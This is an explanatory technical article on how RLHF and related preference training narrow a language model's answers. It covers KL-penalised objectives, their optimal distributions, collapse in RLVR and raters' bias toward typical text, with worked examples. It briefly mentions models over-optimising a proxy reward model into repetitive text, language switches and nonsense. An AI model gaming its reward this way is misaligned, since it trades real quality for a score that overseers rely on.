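# Mode-seeking in RLHF: how preference training narrows a language model's answers, and how far prompt wording can widen or redirect them

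## Modes, sampling and how RLHF trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Meta and most other developers of chat assistants have since adopted it or a similar method. RLHF makes models much easier to use, but it also tends to make them repetitive. Someone who sends the same request many times gets much the same answer back, whereas the model before RLHF would have given more varied answers. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. It matters little when a question has one right answer, but it matters a good deal in fiction, simulated surveys and the search for a hard proof, where many answers are acceptable and the rare ones may include the best.

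### Every reply is a draw

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling program picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The model assigns some probability to every possible answer, including those no user ever sees, and a reply is one draw from this distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats a language model as an estimate of a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

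*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" as an example. Its illustration shows five replies, all the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. In other coffee jokes, a latte goes to therapy because it has too much foam to deal with, an espresso won't solve your problems but is a good shot, and cold brew is coffee on a gap year. Suppose that these four are the only coffee jokes, that a model gives each a 25% chance before preference training, and that afterwards it gives the police report joke 97% and the other three 1% each. These percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

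Here, a mode is a kind of answer on which a model concentrates its probability. This is broader than the statistical meaning, which is the single most probable value. Answers that differ only in phrasing belong to the same mode. For example, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, counted two of ChatGPT's jokes as the same pun, one in which the bicycle fell over because it was two-tired and another in which it couldn't stand up by itself because it was two tired.

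A single reply is almost no evidence of how narrow the distribution is, because the same police report joke could come from the even model or the 97% model. Five replies are better evidence, since the 97% model returns five police reports about 86% of the time and the even model does so about once in a thousand attempts. This is one reason people complain so little about the problem: according to *Generative AI mode collapse*, an entry on the writer Gwern's website, the default answers look polished and the lost variety shows up only across a large body of outputs.

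The obvious remedy is temperature, a setting in the sampling program. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by a number T before turning the scores into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. T = 1 changes nothing. Below 1, the most likely token becomes more likely, and at 0 the program always picks it. Above 1, the probabilities become more even. If each joke were a single token, T = 2 would cut the police report from 97% to about 77% and raise each of the others to about 8%. But real jokes run to many tokens, and a high temperature makes a wrong or senseless token more likely at every step, so it can make the jokes incoherent as well as more varied.

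Some gaps in probability between a model's options are too wide for temperature to even out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls. They also asked it to sample from distributions spelled out in the prompt. On some of these, the top option led the runner-up by 14 nats (natural-log units), or odds of more than a million to one. Turning those odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, and the API allows at most 2.

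### From raw text to a chat assistant

The table gives the inputs and outputs of each stage. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern of supervised fine-tuning, then reward model training, then reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization and training against a checker came later.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large body of text | A base model, which continues any text |
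| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with chosen example answers | A model that replies as an assistant |
| Preference collection | Pairs of answers to the same prompt | A record of which answer each rater preferred |
| Reward modelling | Those records | A model that gives any answer a score |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Prompts, the SFT model and the reward model | A model whose answers score higher |
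| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | The preference records and the SFT model | A preference-trained model, with no separate reward model |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Problems and a program that checks answers | A model that solves more of the problems |

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token well. A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may therefore continue with further questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), because lists of questions are common in its training text. SFT keeps the same loss function but trains the model on example prompts and answers, usually with the loss computed only on the answer, so the model learns to reply "Paris". InstructGPT used around ten thousand such examples, and Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe from the Allen Institute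 for AI, used about a million.

Everything after that depends on somebody's opinion of what a good answer is. People find it hard to put a number on a joke and fairly easy to say which of two jokes they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives the probability of one item beating another from a hidden strength for each. With r(A) and r(B) as the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

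P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimize the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all recorded pairs.

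That number depends only on the prompt and the current answer, not on the model's earlier answers, so the hundredth police report gets the same score as the first.

Reinforcement learning then puts the score to work. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and Lambert describes models that chased it into repeated text, switches of language and nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, most often the SFT model. Training maximises

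average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the reward dominate. Korbak shows that RLHF in this form is a special case of distribution matching, meaning that one particular distribution over answers maximises the objective and training pulls the model towards it.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

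KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers of P(answer) × log( P(answer) / Q(answer) )

It is zero when the two distributions match. It isn't symmetric, and the asymmetry matters for mode collapse. Let P be the narrow joke distribution (97%, 1%, 1%, 1%) and Q the even one.

- KL(narrow ‖ even) = 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.25) + 3 × 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.25) ≈ 1.22 nats
- KL(even ‖ narrow) = 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.97) + 3 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.01) ≈ 2.08 nats

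If the probability of the three rare jokes falls to zero, the upper figure rises only slightly, to 1.39. The lower figure goes to infinity, because the even distribution still assigns probability to jokes that the narrow one never produces.

The RLHF penalty puts the model in training first, a direction that researchers call reverse KL. It heavily penalizes answers that the reference model considered very unlikely, but the penalty for dropping answers that the reference model liked is bounded. A model that starts with an even spread and narrows to 97% on one answer incurs a penalty of 1.22 nats, while a model whose reference is already at 97% would incur 2.08 nats by spreading out evenly again. Lambert shows that the SFT loss equals, up to a constant, KL(data ‖ model), the forward direction, which severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to an answer in the examples. SFT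 doesn't necessarily preserve variety, because if the examples contain one kind of joke, forward KL pulls the model towards that kind.

DPO, which appeared in 2023, aims at the same objective with less machinery. It takes each preference pair and adjusts the language model directly, with the loss

−log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] )

DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. It needs neither a reward model nor fresh sampling, which is why many groups without large budgets adopted it.

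In RLVR, a program scores the model's answers, replacing the reward model trained on human preferences. The program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or runs the generated code against unit tests, and the model earns a reward if it passes. Training may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Because such a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, the developers of several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped the KL penalty to let the model explore further. The penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, though it gives only weak protection against narrowing.

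Actual training recipes are more complicated than the table shows. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went through SFT, a long RLVR run, more SFT on filtered outputs, and then RL with a mixture of verifiable and preference rewards. Developers of the leading commercial models run many such rounds and don't publish the details, so nearly all the evidence about how each stage affects variety comes from open models.

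### Measuring variety

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 1.39 nats for the even jokes and 0.17 for the narrow ones. Raising e to the entropy gives roughly the effective number of jokes, which is 4 before training and about 1.2 after. Higher entropy isn't always better, since a model that strings words together at random also has very high entropy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists random, unhelpful responses as a result of too much entropy.

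Entropy over exact strings also overstates variety, because it counts a reworded pun as a new answer. Researchers therefore distinguish lexical diversity, which is variety in the words (measured, for instance, by the share of distinct word sequences across a set of answers), from semantic diversity, which is variety in what the answers say. They often estimate semantic diversity by having another model convert each answer into a list of numbers and measuring how far apart the lists are. Jentzsch and Kersting assessed it by hand and found repetition that a purely lexical measure would mostly have missed. They collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in early 2023, using ten differently worded requests. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and ignoring differences in opening phrases and formatting reduced these to 128. Just 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the original 1,008 responses, and the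 top four made up about half of the total.

The usual measure for problems with a checkable answer is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each independent sample succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose two models each solve half of a test's problems on a single try. If the first always solves the same half, its pass@10 is still 50%, while if the second has an even chance on every problem, its pass@10 is 99.9%. Extra samples help only if they differ in a way that matters. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes this point about mathematical proofs, where repeated sampling helps when the samples follow distinct lines of reasoning. *PRISM* (2026) adds that once a model's attempts during training have become variants of one solution, reinforcement learning has nothing new to reward and improvement stalls.

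pass@k rewards variety only where it produces a correct answer, and it assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer when it turns up. Jokes have no such checker. A model that produced all four coffee jokes equally often would be more varied than one stuck on the police report. Whether it would be funnier is a separate claim and needs separate evidence.

In the invented example, the gap-year joke still has a 1% chance of appearing, so it is rare but possible. Why does preference training concentrate so much probability on so few answers, when no rater asked for the same joke every time? And can different wording elicit the answers that training has made rare, given that the distribution depends on the prompt as well as the model?

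## The distribution that the RLHF objective asks for

Part of the narrowing comes from the training objective itself. For any given reward model, reference model and penalty strength, exactly one distribution over answers maximizes the objective, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it exactly. This target distribution can put nearly all its probability on one answer. A perfectly trained model would then give that answer almost every time, so a better training algorithm would not reduce the repetition.

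### Deriving the target

Take a single prompt and write y for an answer, so that π(y) is its probability under the model in training and r(y) its reward. The objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, is then a sum over all possible answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Taking −β outside the sum, and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), gives

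J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the terms in square brackets don't generally add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Call their total Z and divide by it:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to π*, KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π matches π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out this algebra, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. KL(π ‖ π*), which measures how far the model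 is from the optimum, is easy to confuse with the KL penalty, which measures its distance from the reference model.

Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently. DPO also depends on it. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z, and the last term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. DPO's loss uses only this difference, so DPO never has to compute Z.

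Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%, and the reward model scores A and B at 1 and C at 1.2. The last column shows the effective number of answers, which is e raised to the entropy.

| | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 2.5 |
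| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| Target at β = 0.01 | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 160 million | nearly 1 | 1.0 |

In the middle row, where β = 0.1, the target balances reward against the KL penalty. It scores about 1.05 on the objective, compared with 1.02 for the unchanged reference model. Putting all the probability on C scores 1.2 − 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.97, which is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.01, the penalty for putting all the probability on C shrinks to 0.023, and doing so is almost exactly optimal.

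The target distribution at β = 0.1 is also more varied than the reference model's, because the reward favours an answer that the reference model seldom gave. So the objective doesn't always narrow the distribution, but it does when the reward favours an answer that was already common, or when β is small enough for the reward to outweigh the reference probabilities.

### The target as a Bayesian update

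*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, the factor e^(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior.

Their example is a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, e^r equals that probability, so by Bayes' rule the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Suppose the reference model gives a curt reply 80% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time, and the curt reply has a 25% chance of being inoffensive while the polite one is certain to be. The weights are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the target gives each reply a probability of 50%.

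On this reading, a small β counts the same evidence repeatedly. Since e^(r/β) is e^r raised to the power 1/β, setting β = 0.1 is equivalent to applying the same piece of evidence ten times. The curt reply's 25% becomes 0.25^10, and its share of the target falls to about 1 in 260,000. An ordinary Bayesian update would count ten reports this way only if they were independent.

Korbak and colleagues explain why the objective includes a KL penalty. Without it, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-reward answer, or on several if they tie. They argue that this collapse is separate from poor exploration, because a training run that sampled every possible text would have the same optimum. They also distinguish it from a faulty reward, because even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that only produced its single best text. They concede that for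 tasks such as translation, people might care only about the best output, though even there the full distribution helps measure the model's uncertainty.

They also credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. This effect depends on the penalty's strength, and they say the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Small differences in reward, large differences in probability

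GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out when the target is narrow. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Z cancels in that ratio, which leaves

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × e^( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

A linear difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely when β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. The small simulated policies they trained matched the formula. Policies trained with a weak penalty collapsed onto the highest-reward option, while those trained with a strong penalty covered more of the good options but also left more probability on bad ones.

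This largely explains how a model can end up telling the same joke every time when raters never asked for that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, e^(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. The target raises those odds to the power 1/β. Take the four coffee jokes from earlier, each at 25% in the reference model, and suppose that raters prefer the police report to each of the others by 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5. If the reward model reproduces those odds and nobody rescales its scores, the target gives the police report 33% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.09. The other three jokes almost disappear, even though four raters in ten preferred each of them to the police report. Part of the raters' preference may also be typicality bias, a liking for familiar text, rather than a judgment of quality.

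β also decides which answer wins when the better one is rarer. Two answers are equally likely in the target when the difference in reward equals β times the difference in log reference probability. In the example with A, B and C, C overtakes A once β falls below 0.2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.11. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition on a toy problem with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The condition put the switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies did change their preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

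According to the RLHF Book's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, developers in the first RLHF work on language models set a target KL instead of fixing β in advance. A controller then adjusted β by at most 2% per update to bring the KL towards the target. A KL target limits the damage to fluency but doesn't guarantee variety. Moving all the probability onto a kind of answer that had a share p in the reference model requires a KL of only −ln p, provided that the wordings within it keep their proportions. A target of 2 nats therefore allows the model to collapse completely onto any kind of answer that started above about 14%.

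### Answers with equal reward keep their old ratio

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities in the target is the same as in the reference model. In the example, A stays twice as likely as B at every β, even when both probabilities are close to zero. Weakening the penalty therefore can't make B as likely as A.

The result matters most for RLVR, where every correct answer typically receives a reward of 1 and every incorrect answer 0. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL penalty into three parts: one for changing the overall success rate, one for redistributing probability among the correct answers, and one for redistributing it among the incorrect answers. Redistributing probability among the correct answers increases the penalty without increasing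 the reward, so the optimal policy leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the target becomes the starting model with the wrong answers filtered out and the proportions among the right ones unchanged. Suppose the starting model solves a problem by a standard method in 9% of attempts and by an unusual one in 1%, and fails in the rest. The filtered target uses the standard method 90% of the time and the unusual one 10%.

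GX-Chen and colleagues write that this kind of training never promotes a low-support answer, meaning one to which the reference model gives little probability. That is right about the ratio between equally rewarded answers, since the objective doesn't bring the two methods in this example any closer to parity. But the unusual method has become ten times as common as before, so a single try is now more likely to find it.

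They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula can explain a strong preference for 1 if the starting model's own preference was strong enough. It can't explain the runs that collapsed onto 2, because the target always leaves 1 more likely, so something besides the shape of the target must have contributed.

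### Three meanings of "mode-seeking"

Researchers use the word "mode-seeking" for at least three different things, and the differences matter because each has a different remedy.

One cause of repetitive answers is a narrow target. The distribution that maximises the objective already concentrates on one kind of answer, so even perfect training produces a repetitive model. GX-Chen and colleagues mean this when they say that the objective causes collapse by design. Only changing the objective, through β, the reward or the reference model, can help with this cause.

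Another is a poor fit. If the target has several modes and the model can't match it exactly, reverse KL favours dropping some of them. For example, a target might be split almost evenly between the police report joke and the gap-year joke, with a one-in-a-million chance for each of 98 incoherent texts. A model with only two settings might either tell the police report joke every time or spread its probability evenly over all 100 texts. The reverse KL to the target is 0.69 nats for the single joke and about 9 for the even spread, so minimising reverse KL selects the single joke. Forward KL is infinite for the single joke, which misses half the target, and 3.9 nats for the even spread, so minimising it selects a model that mostly produces gibberish. This is why textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. But a model flexible enough to match the target would tell both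 jokes in the right proportions, and either divergence would be zero.

The third is a failure of sampling. RLHF and RLVR learn from answers that the model itself produces, so a good answer has to appear before training can reward it. If a run draws 8 samples per prompt and returns to each prompt 100 times, an answer with a constant probability of 0.1% has a 55% chance of appearing at least once, and an answer with a constant probability of one in a million has less than a 0.1% chance. In practice the odds are worse, because the probabilities of rare answers tend to fall as training reinforces the answers it found first. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, an ICML abstract, describes training runs that concentrate on one solution after finding it and stop exploring others. Developers usually estimate the KL penalty from the same samples, so the penalty does little to bring back an answer that has stopped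 appearing.

Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. GX-Chen and colleagues treat a language model as a flexible distribution that can fit a complicated target, and conclude that the direction of the KL matters less than the shape of the target. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the reverse direction, as does *Beyond Mode Collapse*. They argue that as β shrinks, the reward term dominates the training signal and the model loses variety even where the target contains it.

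Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 solvable problems in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They kept the target fixed at the filtered starting model and varied the divergence that training minimised. Versions close to forward KL had the best coverage, the share of held-out theorems with at least one correct proof in 256 attempts. Versions close to reverse KL did better on a single attempt. The choice of divergence would have made no difference if all the models had matched the target, so how well a real model fits the target matters as well as the target itself, at least on hard proofs. But no choice of divergence can help a model whose target contains only one mode.

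The formula describes the optimum but not how fast a given run approaches it, so a model that stops training well short of a narrow target may keep most of its variety. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on real chat prompts. After training with two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 and 3.88, compared with 4.01 before. With standard errors of about 0.25, that is no detectable loss, though a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19.

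### Why a forward-KL penalty need not widen the target

If reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is mass-covering, an obvious remedy is to turn the penalty around and subtract β × KL(π_ref ‖ π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't do what the textbook description suggests. Maximising reward minus a forward-KL penalty isn't the same as minimising forward KL to some fixed target, because the reward term is still an average over the model's own answers. Its optimum has a different formula:

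π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability grows as its reward approaches Λ. Answers with equal reward have equal denominators, so the ratio of their probabilities again stays the same.

Solving for Λ in the example with A, B and C gives the following targets, in that order.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
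|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59, 0.29, 0.12 | 0.59, 0.29, 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.37, 0.18, 0.45 | 0.28, 0.14, 0.59 |
| 0.01 | nearly 0, nearly 0, nearly 1 | 0.03, 0.015, 0.955 |

At β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives the narrower target. At β = 0.01, it protects A and B somewhat, because their shares shrink roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially, but a user would still get C 19 times out of 20. The direction of the penalty changes how quickly the target narrows as β falls, but either direction can produce a narrow target.

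In practice, a forward KL penalty does seem to keep more variety in some settings, but that doesn't always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, and found that reverse KL gave better results in mathematics. It suggests that this is probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than mathematical reasoning needs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), however, argue that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to stop RLVR from improving success on a single attempt at the expense of success over many. Both positions can hold, since extra entropy that makes a single answer less accurate may still make it more likely that at least one of a few hundred is correct.

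### Collapse without any penalty

RLVR recipes that omit the KL penalty maximize only expected reward. When several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training still drives the model toward one of them.

They strip the problem down to a model that picks one of several outcomes through a softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, its reward minus the current average. The gradient with respect to the raw score of outcome i is p_i × a_i. The log of the ratio between two outcomes is the difference between their raw scores, so it changes at the rate

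p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains more probability, which makes its next update larger too. The calculation uses the exact gradient and no samples, so this effect doesn't depend on exploration.

The drift requires some worse outcome to keep the average reward down. Sinha and colleagues write that this argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards, but by their own equation, if every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. Suppose that two correct methods start at 40% and 20%, and failures make up the other 40%. By the time failures fall to 0.4% under the equation, the ratio between the two methods has grown from 2 to 1 to about 12 to 1, although both earned the same reward throughout. The drift slows as failures become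 rare, because the advantages shrink, but it never reverses.

A KL penalty changes the end point, since the target then holds the ratio at 2 to 1. But when β is small, the penalty pulls only weakly toward that ratio. Among the correct answers, a ratio of 12 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 adds about 0.19 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.001, that lowers the objective by 0.0002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. This weak pull may help explain why the runs with 1 and 2 collapsed when their target didn't require it, though GX-Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

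Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move across a grid to either of two end points with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. They applied GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the average of a group, and added a bonus for entropy. The policy found both end points early on but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly 100% of the time. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would have taken it there 83% of the time, so the difference in the number of paths explains only part of the imbalance.

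They also tested language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid solutions, all known in advance. After ordinary GRPO training with a KL penalty, the models' samples covered 16% of the valid solutions in causal inference, 32% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes and 9.5% in a Boolean rules task. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, which cancels the multiplier in the equation, raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. This is decent evidence that the multiplier contributes to collapse in real models. It doesn't show how much of the loss came from the multiplier and how much from the models' starting preferences, because the correction counteracts both.

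### Two objections

Every possible answer keeps some probability in the target, because the reference model gives each one some probability and an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this as a corollary and concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a collapse to exactly zero. In the example at β = 0.01, answer A, which the reference model gave 60% of the time, has a probability of about 1.2 × 10^−8. A user would need around 80 million samples on average to see it once. That is mode collapse by any definition based on what repeated samples look like. The objection does contain the useful point that the target belongs to one prompt. A different prompt has its own reference probabilities and rewards, so an answer that has practically vanished under one prompt can be common under another.

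The other objection is that reverse KL can be better than imitation at preserving what a model already knew. The formulas partly support this. The SFT loss doesn't include the reference model, so if the examples contain only answer C, the optimum is C every time. RLHF at β = 0.1 also moves towards C but leaves 55% of the probability on A and B. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that in a toy problem with two Gaussian modes, a suitable reward makes the KL-regularised optimum match the desired mixture exactly.

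The reward in that toy problem is positive for outputs that the reference model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often, so whoever writes it has to know the right mixture beforehand. An ordinary reward model scores an answer without regard to how common it is. The advantage over imitation also doesn't hold everywhere in practice. Li and colleagues report that under RLVR, a drop in success over many attempts often comes with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before.

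Even where the objection is right about knowledge, it doesn't address variety. Keeping old knowledge mostly concerns how a model handles other prompts, while mode collapse concerns the spread of its answers to the same prompt. A model can retain its knowledge of French, chemistry and chess openings through preference training and still give the same joke every time it is asked for one about coffee.

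## How raters' preference for typical text adds to the narrowing

The formula for the target distribution takes the reward as given. In RLHF, the reward comes from people comparing answers, so anything that sways their choices affects the reward, whether or not it is related to quality. If raters even slightly favor the kind of answer the model already gives most often, a perfect optimizer will make that answer more common still. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that this bias persists as the preference data grow, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

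### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias. They base the idea on psychology findings that people come to like what they have met before, judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and look less critically at information that fits their expectations. Those findings predate chatbots, so they make the bias plausible in raters but don't establish it.

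Their model of the reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y) + ε

where r_true is what the answer is really worth, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The log-probability under a base model serves as the measure of typicality, because pretraining teaches a base model to give high probability to text that resembles its training data.

Putting this reward into the target gives

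π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^( (r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε) / β )

The middle term, e^(α log π_ref(y)/β), is the same as π_ref(y)^(α/β), so it merges with the π_ref(y) in front. The noise term is equal for all answers to a prompt and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. That leaves

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, γ is 1 and equally good answers keep their old ratio, however small β is. With it, equally good answers no longer earn equal rewards, and the target raises their old ratio to the power γ. Here is what happens to three equally good answers:

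| | A | B | C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| γ = 2 (α equal to β) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| γ = 5 (α four times β) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

The effect is the same as lowering the temperature of the distribution over whole answers to 1/γ. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker, which matters most when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

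The bias can also lower the quality of the model's answers. For a better but rarer answer to become more likely than a common one, its lead in true quality must exceed (α + β) times the difference in log reference probability, instead of β times. Shrinking β therefore no longer reduces the required lead to zero. Suppose α = 0.4, β = 0.1, and unbiased raters would prefer C to A by 60 to 40. C is 23 times as likely as A in the target with an unbiased reward, but A is 1.7 times as likely as C with the biased reward.

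The exponent applies to exact texts, not to kinds of answer. Suppose the reference model tells two equally good jokes equally often, one always in the same words and the other in ten equally likely wordings. At γ = 2, the joke with the fixed wording gets 0.5² / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²), or 91%, of their combined probability. If this mathematical model is right, stock puns have an advantage over ideas that people phrase in many ways.

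Zhang and colleagues use the same model, π_ref, to measure typicality and to compute the KL penalty. In practice the penalty is usually computed against the SFT model, while a base model better reflects what readers find familiar. With separate models, the target becomes π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β). This still favours familiar text, but it no longer sharpens a single distribution. It could widen the model's answers if SFT had made them unusual.

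### The evidence from rating data

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers, matching answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to test whether the more typical answer in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

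Raters did tend to prefer the more typical answer. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1 of getting the higher rating, or roughly a 59% chance. On all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for differences in correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

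Zhang and colleagues also ran a cruder check on four more datasets and five smaller base models. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, they counted how often the base model gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The researchers summarize this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the two lowest rates are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above it, and the margin of error with 2,500 pairs is about 2 points. The lowest rates came from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, in which people compared summaries. In UltraFeedback, where the rates were 57.5% to 60.2%, GPT-4 did the judging, so that result isn't evidence about human raters.

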